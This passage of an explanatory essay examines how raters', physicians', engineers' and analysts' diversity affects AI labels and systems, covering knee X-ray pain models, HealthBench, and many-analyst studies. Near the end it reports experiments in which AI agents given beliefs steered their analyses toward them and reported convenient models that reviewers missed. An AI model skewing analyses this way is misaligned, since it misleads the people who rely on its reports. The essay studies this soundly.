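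Some disagreement between raters is error. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A dataset that keeps every rating also keeps these errors, and someone has to separate them from sincere differences. Google tried to do this by removing 19 raters. Raters who give every conversation the same label are easy to spot, but a quality check that excluded people for disagreeing with the others too often could remove the minority views that the dataset was meant to record.

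Whether a single label is appropriate also depends on the dataset's purpose. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) distinguishes datasets that apply one fixed definition from datasets that record how people see a text. A platform that has banned certain slurs needs raters to apply the ban consistently, and it can train a small team to do so. If a dataset is meant to record how people see a text, a single label discards the differences between their views.

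Their survey covers 135 datasets of hate speech and similar abuse in 36 languages. In 48 of them, the creators settled disagreements between raters by simple majority, and in nine they deleted the items on which raters disagreed. For 78 datasets, the creators reported nothing about who the raters were. Age and gender were among the details reported most often, for 33 datasets each, while political leanings were reported for only three. Anyone who trains a filter on one of the 78 would have to pay for new ratings to check whether a different group of raters would have labelled the posts differently.

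## Expert labels: knee X-rays and physicians' disagreement

Some labels require training that crowdworkers don't have. Judging how badly arthritis has damaged a knee takes a specialist, and developers usually treat the specialist's answer as correct. In 2021 Emma Pierson and four colleagues compared radiologists' grades of knee damage with the predictions of a model trained on patients' reports of pain. The grades accounted for 9% of the gap in reported pain between Black patients and others, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%.

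### A grade from 1957

Radiologists rate knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe). They look for signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale on white British populations and published it in 1957.

The grade predicts pain poorly. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) found in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* that patients reported significant pain in 19% of knees with grade 0 and little or none in 27% of knees with grade 4.

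Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans whose X-rays get the same grade. One explanation is that stress, isolation or other conditions outside the knee make the same damage hurt more. Another is that their knees have damage that the grade misses. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgery and physical therapy can help only with causes inside the knee.

Pierson and colleagues used data on 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. At each visit, patients answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers were used to score each knee from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). By the usual threshold of 86.1, Black patients in the test sample had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for all patients.

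### Training on patients' reports

The researchers trained a neural network to predict a knee's pain score from an X-ray. They built the model with 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations of another 1,295 patients. Of the test patients, 16% were Black, 39% had an income below $50,000 and 38% had not graduated from college.

During training, the network minimized

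(Y − Ŷ)² + λ · Σ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²,

where Y is the patient's pain score, Ŷ is the network's prediction, and the Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists had graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. The second term steers the network towards features with a medical meaning, and λ sets how much it counts. The experts' labels therefore still had a part in training, although the main target was the patient's report.

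To calculate how much of the racial gap each measure accounts for, the researchers fitted the equation

pain = a + b · group + c · severity,

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. Without the severity term, b is simply the difference in average pain, 10.6 points. With it, b is the difference that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure. The share accounted for is the fall in b divided by its original value. The researchers repeated the calculation for income and education.

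| Patients compared | Gap in pain score | Gap after adjusting for the grade | Gap after adjusting for the model's score | Share due to grade | Share due to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The estimates are uncertain, but the 95% interval for the model's share of the racial gap (33% to 56%) is far above the interval for the grade's share (3% to 16%). Better images did not help the experts account for more of the gap. In the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, radiologists' readings of the scan accounted for 2% of the gap, and the model's score accounted for 52%.

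The model explained 16% of the variation in pain and the grade 10%, so neither predicts an individual's pain well. As with the ratings of chatbot conversations, the effect on group averages can still be large.

More than half of the racial gap remained. UNC School of Medicine reports outside comment on the study that points to psychological and social causes, such as the stress of systemic racism.

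The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage by the model's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody has tested whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

More recent hospital records show a similar mismatch between X-rays and pain. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients of a large US health system into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. About half of the Black patients and a quarter of the white patients were in the group whose pain was much worse than their X-rays suggested. In that group, 55% had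 a knee replacement at some point, compared with 85% in the group with the most visible damage. The records don't show whether the extra pain came from the knee.

### Diverse patients, the same experts

Pierson and colleagues took their labels from patients instead of radiologists, and they also tested how much the variety of patients in their sample mattered. They retrained the network without any Black patients, then on five training sets of the same size that kept Black patients but left out randomly chosen non-Black patients. When the network was trained without Black patients, its score accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times when they were included. Removing poorer or less educated patients had similar effects.

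The grade accounts for 9% of the gap, a model trained on non-Black patients' pain reports for about 20%, and the same kind of model trained on a mixed sample for about 43%. Changing the label therefore brought roughly a third of the improvement, and including Black patients brought the rest. Removing Black patients also removed many painful knees, but this can't have changed the training data much, because by a rough calculation from the published figures, 34% of knees were in severe pain without Black patients and 38% with them.

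This is some of the best evidence that diverse data can improve a system, because the researchers held the amount of data constant and varied only which patients it came from. The study doesn't show whether diverse experts would help, since nobody compared a uniform panel of radiologists with a varied one. A varied panel would probably have made little difference if its members all used the same grading scale, which defines the features that count. A radiologist who suspected that the scale missed something in Black patients' knees would have had nowhere to record it.

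The knee X-ray study is also not evidence about participation, because the patients answered a questionnaire for a general study of arthritis and did not choose what the model would predict. Ziad Obermeyer, one of Pierson's co-authors, had also led the study of the hospital algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. In both studies, researchers found the problem by checking the usual label against another measure of patients' health.

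Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, consider whether such a model might be less accurate for white patients than for Black patients. They call this possibility speculative and argue it would be acceptable if the doctors who use the model still reach fair decisions. Pierson and colleagues found that the model predicted pain better than the grade did for both Black and non-Black patients, so white patients would not lose accuracy compared with current practice.

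### Refried beans and beer

Grote and Keeling also point out that Pierson and colleagues give no causal explanation of the pain. Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network used, and those features may have nothing to do with damage to the knee.

In 2024 researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, showed how easily this can happen. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they trained networks on more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate, which is still remarkable because avoiding them leaves no trace in a knee. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks were ResNet18s, the same type that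 Pierson and colleagues had used.

The networks had learned shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in a particular dataset for irrelevant reasons. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people near one hospital eat more refried beans, a network that recognizes the hospital's X-rays can predict who eats them. The researchers had little success removing the shortcuts, because a network that couldn't use one would learn another. It could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray.

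The same thing could have inflated the 43%. In the equation for pain, the gap falls by c times the difference in average severity between the two groups. It fell by 4.5 points and c was a little under 1, so the model must have predicted about 5 points more pain for Black patients on average. The calculation attributes all 5 points to knee damage, but the gap would also have shrunk if the network had recognized some patients as Black and predicted more pain for that reason. This is a realistic worry, since *SHORTKIT-ML* lists demographic attributes among the things researchers have recovered from radiology models.

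Pierson and colleagues found that the model's score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group. The network must therefore have recognized something besides race, but recognizing race could still account for part of the 5 points.

They also trained the network on four of the five clinical sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. A network can't use the peculiarities of a site it has never seen, so site-specific shortcuts explain at most part of the result. This is the strongest reply to the beans and beer study, although it doesn't rule out that the network used signs of race that look the same at every site.

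The researchers' image maps are weaker evidence. They showed that the network relied mainly on the area around the knee joint, not on markings elsewhere in the image. But *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical images, found that a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong feature. Hill and colleagues cropped their X-rays to a square around the knee to keep out site markings, and their model explained 14% of the variation in pain, nearly as much as Pierson's. But cropping can't remove differences in how X-ray machines render bone.

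The objection also affects the retraining test. A network that has never seen a Black patient can't learn to associate signs of being Black with pain. The rise from 20% to 43% could therefore mean that the network learned about damage that is more common in Black patients' knees, or that it learned to recognize Black patients. It predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients, which supports the first explanation but doesn't show how much each contributed. The objection doesn't apply to the 20%, which is still more than twice the grade's share.

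To settle the matter, researchers would have to identify the damage. Ordinary X-rays may contain information that the grade doesn't capture. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference*, report that a network can infer MRI-defined damage to cartilage and meniscus from standard X-rays. But they used the same Osteoarthritis Initiative data, so their result needs testing on other data too.

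### Physicians as judges of chatbots

A reading of a knee X-ray can be checked against the patient's own report of pain. A chatbot's medical advice often has no such outside check, so developers rely on physicians' opinions of it. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well language models handle conversations about health. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes an outside researcher who admired the breadth of the test, which involved 262 physicians from 60 countries who together covered 49 languages and 26 specialties.

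The physicians wrote criteria for what a good answer should contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, then grades each answer against the criteria. The diversity of the physicians can therefore affect the scores through the criteria, but a single model does the grading.

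To check the program, OpenAI had physicians mark some answers themselves. The data cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, an answer and one of 34 shared criteria. 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements of "met" or "not met", with two judgements for nearly every case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, and two physicians choosing at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time.

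Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed where the variation comes from. They used the model

judgement = average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder.

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in judgements and differences between criteria for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% explained by neither. The physicians' share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they said "met". A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would say "met" about 69% of the time, against an average of 76%. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual marking habits, but leaving out their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

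Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remainder to individual cases and treat it as disagreement. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences in quality between answers, such as when both physicians agree that one answer met a criterion and another did not.

We can roughly separate the sources of variance using the rate of disagreement. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree, which here is about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18. Subtracting the variance due to physicians' general leniency from the variance within cases gives the last row of this table.

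| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The physician's general leniency | 2% |
| The criterion | 16% |
| Real differences between cases | 23% |
| Disagreement about the same case that leniency doesn't explain | 59% |

This last part is still the largest. Some of it must be inconsistency, since a physician may judge the same answer differently on another day. No physician in the data marked a case twice, so nobody can tell how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

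Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, a cause of disagreement that developers can do something about. Other physicians had checked 8,526 cases for these problems. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases that had them, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medical facts themselves were uncertain. Physicians seem able to agree that a question has no clear answer, but they fill in missing details differently. A developer could reduce the disagreement by stating the patient's age or symptoms in the conversation, though the effect is limited, since these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

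### Countries and specialties

HealthBench's physicians came from 60 countries, but the published judgements identify them only by anonymous numbers, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not examine nationality, gender or ethnicity. If physicians from some countries were generally stricter than others, that difference would be part of the 2.4% attributed to the physician, so it can't be large. Country might still matter for particular cases. A doctor who often treats malaria may judge advice about a fever differently from one who never does, and the analysis would count that difference in the remainder. The studies of crowdworkers left the same possibility open.

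There is some direct evidence that physicians' views vary by country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reports a survey on whether a chatbot should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Among medical professionals, 57% favoured adaptation in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Language models told to answer as medical professionals from these countries did not reproduce the differences, so a developer who used them in place of the real respondents would have missed the disagreement. The models preferred consistency 84% of the time overall, compared with 54% for the real professionals.

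Physicians from one country also disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models had answered clinical questions in German correctly. On average, two physicians agreed on 84% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, averaged 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The physicians disagreed even though the questions had answers they could call right or wrong, so some disagreement is likely on any panel, whatever its makeup.

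Specialty is a form of cognitive diversity whose effect is harder to establish. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less about cases in their own field, but they had to guess each physician's field from the cases that person had marked. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, declined to choose in 22 scenarios, mostly outside that field. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers kept only the other 19, because the gastroenterologist's caution had looked like disagreement. A developer who recruits many specialties should therefore also record which questions each person feels able to answer.

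### Who counts as an expert

HealthBench's panel varied in nationality and specialty, but all its members were physicians. Developers seldom treat patients with long experience of a disease as experts, though someone who has lived with diabetes for thirty years may notice that a chatbot's advice is impractical even if it is medically correct.

*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) reviewed 112 papers on building machine learning systems that had a term such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in the title. In 51 of them, the researchers gave no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert. Readers could often infer the criteria from other details, but 29 papers had no obvious definition. Researchers who gave criteria mostly relied on education, certificates or a job. They used work experience less often, and life experience outside a profession hardly at all.

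In the reviewed projects, experts took part in data collection 44 times, usually by labelling examples, but in problem formulation only four times. A physician who only labels X-rays decides whether each one shows arthritis, but has no say in whether arthritis is the right thing to predict. In the knee study, the choice of what to predict mattered more than the labelling. A search of titles misses projects that involved experts but didn't mention them in the title, and the review covers only papers in English.

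Díaz and Smith draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position shapes what they can know. Their main example is a study by Patton and colleagues (2019), who wanted to identify Twitter posts that might lead to violence. Graduate students in social work and members of the community both labelled the posts. The community members had trained the students, but still recognized details about gang interactions that the students missed.

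The students had formal qualifications in a relevant field, so most of the papers in the review would have called them the experts. Their mistakes could have had serious consequences if the police or social workers had acted on a model trained on their labels. Díaz and Smith note that it is unclear how the differences between the two sets of labels affected a model's performance, which is a common gap in this field.

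## Development: 400 engineers on one prediction task

Many people who call for a more diverse AI workforce expect developers from underrepresented groups to build less biased systems. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested this by giving about 400 engineers the same prediction task. It found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased algorithms. But men's algorithms tended to share the same errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

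### The engineers and their assignment

About 80% of the engineers were students in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, who did the task as graded homework. More than half of these students had already graduated, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The rest of the engineers were freelancers from an online platform, with almost four years of experience on average. Cowgill and colleagues report that there were 60 freelancers and that they made up 20% of the engineers, but 60 is 15% of 400. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), a public registration of the experiment, lists a planned sample of 200 freelancers and 264 students, so the results depend more on students than the researchers intended.

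Of the engineers, 71% were men; 52% were East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino. This made them slightly more diverse than US software engineers as a whole. At the time, women made up an even smaller share of AI research staff at Facebook (15%) and Google (10%), according to *Discriminating Systems*, a 2019 report for the AI Now Institute by Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford.

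Each engineer built an algorithm to predict a person's maths score from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. The researchers knew these people's actual scores, so they could measure errors without relying on anyone's opinion of who was good at maths.

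They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Biased sample | Reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased sample | The same reminder and a short paper on correcting biased samples |

According to the registration, the biased sample contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. An algorithm trained on such a sample will tend to underestimate women. The paper for the fourth group explained in plain language how to correct for this. One common method is reweighting, which Amsterdam's developers used on Smart Check. For example, if women with high scores had a quarter of the normal chance of being in the sample, reweighting counts each one who is in it four times.

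Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards at random. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some could earn more extra credit for doing better.

To test for discrimination, the researchers had the algorithms score pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm gives the man a higher score, only gender can explain the difference. This test misses indirect discrimination, because an algorithm that ignores gender can still mark people down for working part-time, which is more common among women. The comparison with real scores can reveal this indirect bias.

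### What the data and the advice changed

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with the representative sample produced less biased algorithms, but about a third of the benefit came from their working longer hours and responding more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good. Some of what looks like careless programming may therefore result from poor data.

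The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly without making them less biased. This is possible because an algorithm's average squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias here is the average error in one direction, such as scoring women 10 points too low. The reminder mainly reduced variance, which is how widely the errors scatter around that average.

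Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. This may partly reflect their skill, because the researchers randomized who received the paper but not who understood it. Most engineers didn't follow the paper's advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

### Women, minorities and implicit bias

The engineers also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words for men and women with words for career and family. A low score is supposed to show less unconscious bias. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers with low scores wrote less biased code.

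This result is fairly informative about gender, since about 120 of the engineers were women, but it is very weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers. There were only about 20 of them, and about 15 would have worked with the biased data if random assignment split them evenly across the four groups. An experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference between 15 people and everyone else.

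The researchers found that prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly among men. If one man's algorithm overestimated an applicant, another man's was likely to overestimate the same applicant. A woman's algorithm was about as accurate but made different errors. VentureBeat at first misreported the findings as showing that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected the headline and text, but the article's web address still contains the claim.

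### Why the correlation of errors matters

Suppose two engineers each build an algorithm, and their employer averages the predictions. Let each algorithm's errors have a variance of 1, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The variance of the average error is

(1 + 1 + 2*r*) / 4 = (1 + *r*) / 2.

If *r* = 1, both algorithms make the same errors and the employer gains nothing from the second one. If *r* = 0, the variance falls by half. For a team of *n* engineers, the formula becomes *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. The correlations in this table are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

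| Number of algorithms averaged | Error variance at *r* = 0.8 | Error variance at *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Very many | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Two engineers with less similar errors do better than any number of engineers with very similar ones. Averaging can reduce error even when the second engineer is less accurate than the first, which is a statistical version of the point that the best group need not consist of the best individuals. If the second algorithm has an error variance of 1.5, averaging lowers the variance from 1 to 0.87 when *r* = 0.4, but raises it to about 1.11 when *r* = 0.8.

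The averaging argument for mixed teams is limited to accuracy. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If both algorithms score women 10 points too low on average, the combined algorithm will too. VentureBeat's corrected article still concludes that diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", which goes beyond the finding.

The gain also requires separate algorithms. If a man and a woman discuss the task and agree to use his method, the result has the same errors as his algorithm alone. Averaging works best when people do not influence each other, but information elaboration requires them to talk, so an employer can't get the most out of both with the same way of working.

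Gender may not be the best way to find engineers who make different errors. For example, if men's errors are similar because men more often chose the same type of model, the employer could ask two men to use different types. If pairs of women also make dissimilar errors, a team of women would gain as much from averaging its predictions as a mixed team.

### Engineers who worked alone

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that the experiment left diversity few ways to have an effect. The engineers worked alone, so nobody could question a colleague's assumptions. The researchers had already chosen the prediction target, the information the engineers could use and the measure of success, mean squared error. They had also disguised the variable names. An engineer who once left work to raise children may know that a gap in employment is a poor guide to a woman's maths skills, but can't use this knowledge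 without knowing which column records employment gaps.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga acknowledge that many engineers work on tasks that others have defined. The experiment is therefore relevant to an employer who hires engineers for such jobs and hopes that their backgrounds alone will make the software fairer. It is much less relevant to a team that decides together what to build.

Still, the set-up left engineers room to reduce the bias in their predictions, since those who understood the technical paper did so. If women had been much more likely than men to suspect the sample and correct it unprompted, the experiment could have shown this. The objection is stronger for knowledge of what the variables mean, which the disguised names made useless, and for anything that depends on discussion.

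### Pairs of students and a loan system

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to what Fazelpour and De-Arteaga ask for, because its participants worked together and judged what a system should do. In 27 pairs, software students discussed a list of possible features for an AI system that assesses loan applications, and each pair gave every feature a priority from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build now). Eight features promoted fairness, such as considering other evidence for customers with little credit history. Eight threatened it, such as flagging applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and eight were neutral.

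The researchers formed the pairs at random and afterwards asked the students about their gender, race, sexual orientation, disability and other attributes. They compared pairs by sexual orientation because this gave two groups of similar size: 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member and 14 with two heterosexual students.

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
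| Unfair features rated 1 (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features rated 4 (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Sum of these two | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rated 1 or unfair features rated 4 (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

On average, pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected almost one more unfair feature than the other pairs, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, by half a feature. The overall difference is 0.42 of a decision out of 16. The difference in outright mistakes, in the last row, is even smaller and may not exist. If you instead calculate mistakes by subtracting from 16 all the other ratings that Magalhães and colleagues report, you get 2.23 for pairs with an LGBTQ member and 2.21 for the others.

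The researchers thought the sample was too small for statistical tests, so the differences may be due to chance. The groups may also have differed in gender, income or interest in fairness. The students' comments fit the researchers' explanation that diverse pairs thought more about inclusion and the other pairs more about business, but there were exceptions. One pair with an LGBTQ member wrote that it had tried to lower the bank's risks and raise its profit. The paper's title therefore overstates the strength of the results.

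Two other studies rely on practitioners' views. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on the experience of four AI teams at a large software company in Brazil and Portugal. It identifies six roles of diversity, including helping a team spot bias and bringing empathy to development. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists a team of similar people among the warning signs of bias that practitioners described, and adds that diversity is about more than demographics. Practitioners may notice things that an experiment misses, but neither study compared the bias of systems built by diverse teams with that of systems built by uniform teams.

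### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

Other experiments have given analysts far more freedom over their methods than Cowgill's engineers had. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes one in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

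Varied results do not show that the analysts' backgrounds or opinions caused the variation. A later experiment allows a test of the role of opinions. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave teams of researchers the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis, the 158 researchers in 71 of these teams said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative (immigration reduces support) to strongly positive.

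The first analysis concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the variation. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the data and disagreed. They point out that the first analysis had compared the effect of the researchers' views while holding their choice of methods constant. If researchers with different views choose different methods, this hides the effect of their views. Similarly, comparing only days when the roads are equally wet would hide the effect of rain on accidents.

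| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 11.9% | – | 2.8% |
| Estimates that were significantly positive | 3.7% | – | 5.9% |
| Average score from other researchers | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The raw gap between the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams' estimates was 0.033. It grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, size, statistical skills and experience. The adjusted gap is as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the adjusted estimates.

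They attribute about two thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices. These were whether to merge questions about different social programmes into one measure, count all immigrants in a country or only new arrivals, use a multilevel model, include every available country, and include data from 2016. No single choice made much difference, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that led to the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that led to the most positive.

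Other participants, who judged the methods without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced, gave the best scores to teams with moderate views. Strong views may lead to worse research, or the judges may have preferred conventional methods, which are not necessarily closer to the truth.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon disputed this finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that Borjas and Breznau's variable coding in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradict the hypothesis. When they restored these data points, the effect of the researchers' views was no longer significant.

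A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, explains how the four teams dropped out. The model had a separate term for each category of academic discipline. If a category contains only one team, its term fits that team's average exactly, so the team contributes nothing to the estimated effect of members' views. The effect also appears only after the adjustment for discipline, and Borjas and Breznau did not explain why differences between disciplines would have hidden it in the raw data.

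In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had run 883 alternative models and found a statistically significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient 10% threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. The critics and the original researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same data, as the 71 teams had.

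A finding that depends on four teams out of 71 is weak evidence, whoever is right about the coding. Only nine teams were anti-immigration, and some researchers may have hidden such views from the organizers. The researchers' views also weren't randomly assigned, so something else about them could explain both their opinions and their methods. Bertran and colleagues add that in both the red card and the immigration experiments, the original analyses found little connection between researchers' expectations and their results.

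Even if the effect is real, it concerns political diversity. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy, and a team of mixed gender and ethnicity may agree completely about that. Anyone using the study to argue for more women in AI development would have to show that women hold different views on the question at hand and that these views affect their technical choices. An employer worried about political bias would do better to look for differences of opinion directly.

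The study also does not show that a politically mixed team gets closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social programmes. A mixed team might notice more weaknesses in each method, or it might compromise on a conventional method.

The variation between analysts is better established than its causes. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Conclusions Often Diverge When Hundreds of Researchers Reanalyze the Same Data* (2026) describes a larger project, in which at least five people independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published claims. About three quarters of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but only about a third produced nearly the same number as the original. Jan Landwehr, a marketing professor at the university, sees the findings as a reason for exchange between diverse research teams. The findings support having several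 people analyse important data, but they don't show that these people should differ in background.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now do the kind of work that Cowgill and colleagues gave their engineers. They write the code, fit the models and draft a report on the results. Researchers can also assign beliefs to agents at random and then watch every step of the analysis, which they can't do with people.

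Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the immigration question and three others about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph describing one belief, and another 20 received a paragraph describing the opposite belief. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 models in ten rounds and then chose one to report.

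The agents' results leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 that Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. The human figure comes from the same disputed data, so the percentage is not a reliable measure of how well agents imitate people. The gap between the agents is firmer evidence, because only their assigned beliefs differed. A smaller gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

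In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, partly because the agents interpreted the same numbers differently. In a simple model, immigration appeared to slightly reduce support for welfare. An anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and added controls for them. At the end, agents also tended to report models that suited their beliefs better than their average attempt did.

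These biases are hard to detect in a finished report. A separate AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the analyses, and both sides' analyses passed at similar rates. Human experts checked 40 of the analyses, and a majority approved 31. A reader would need to see the models an agent rejected to know that it had picked a convenient one.

Bertran and colleagues ran a similar experiment with almost 5,000 analyses of three other datasets. The share of analyses that supported a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents that expected it to be false and agents told to hunt for support. Agents that merely expected it to be true differed only modestly from those that expected it to be false.

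An analysis in Miao and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 400 would cost less than $700. But averaging the predictions of 400 copies of one agent gains little if the copies make similar errors, just as it gains little with engineers whose errors are highly correlated. Bertran and colleagues found that different language models often reached different conclusions from the same data, so a developer could get more variety by using several models. It is unknown whether the models' errors are less correlated than those of two men in Cowgill's experiment.

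People still decide what the agents should predict, which data they receive, how to measure success and what to do with the answer. They also write the instructions, which can steer the agents toward a result without mentioning that result. Miao and colleagues suggest running many agents on the same question and checking how unusual a reported result is among the agents' results. When they applied this check to the immigration study by human analysts, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5% of possible results. A developer could use the same check on a loan model, but someone would first have to decide which alternative models are reasonable.

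## Preference feedback: whose ratings shape chatbots

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This model can continue a document, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. To turn it into a chatbot, developers show people several answers to the same message, ask which is best and train the model to give more answers like the ones people chose. This preference feedback affects what the chatbot recommends, how it talks and which requests it refuses. The people who give the feedback could influence a chatbot that millions use, but how much depends on which answers they compare and how developers combine their ratings.

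### From comparisons to behaviour

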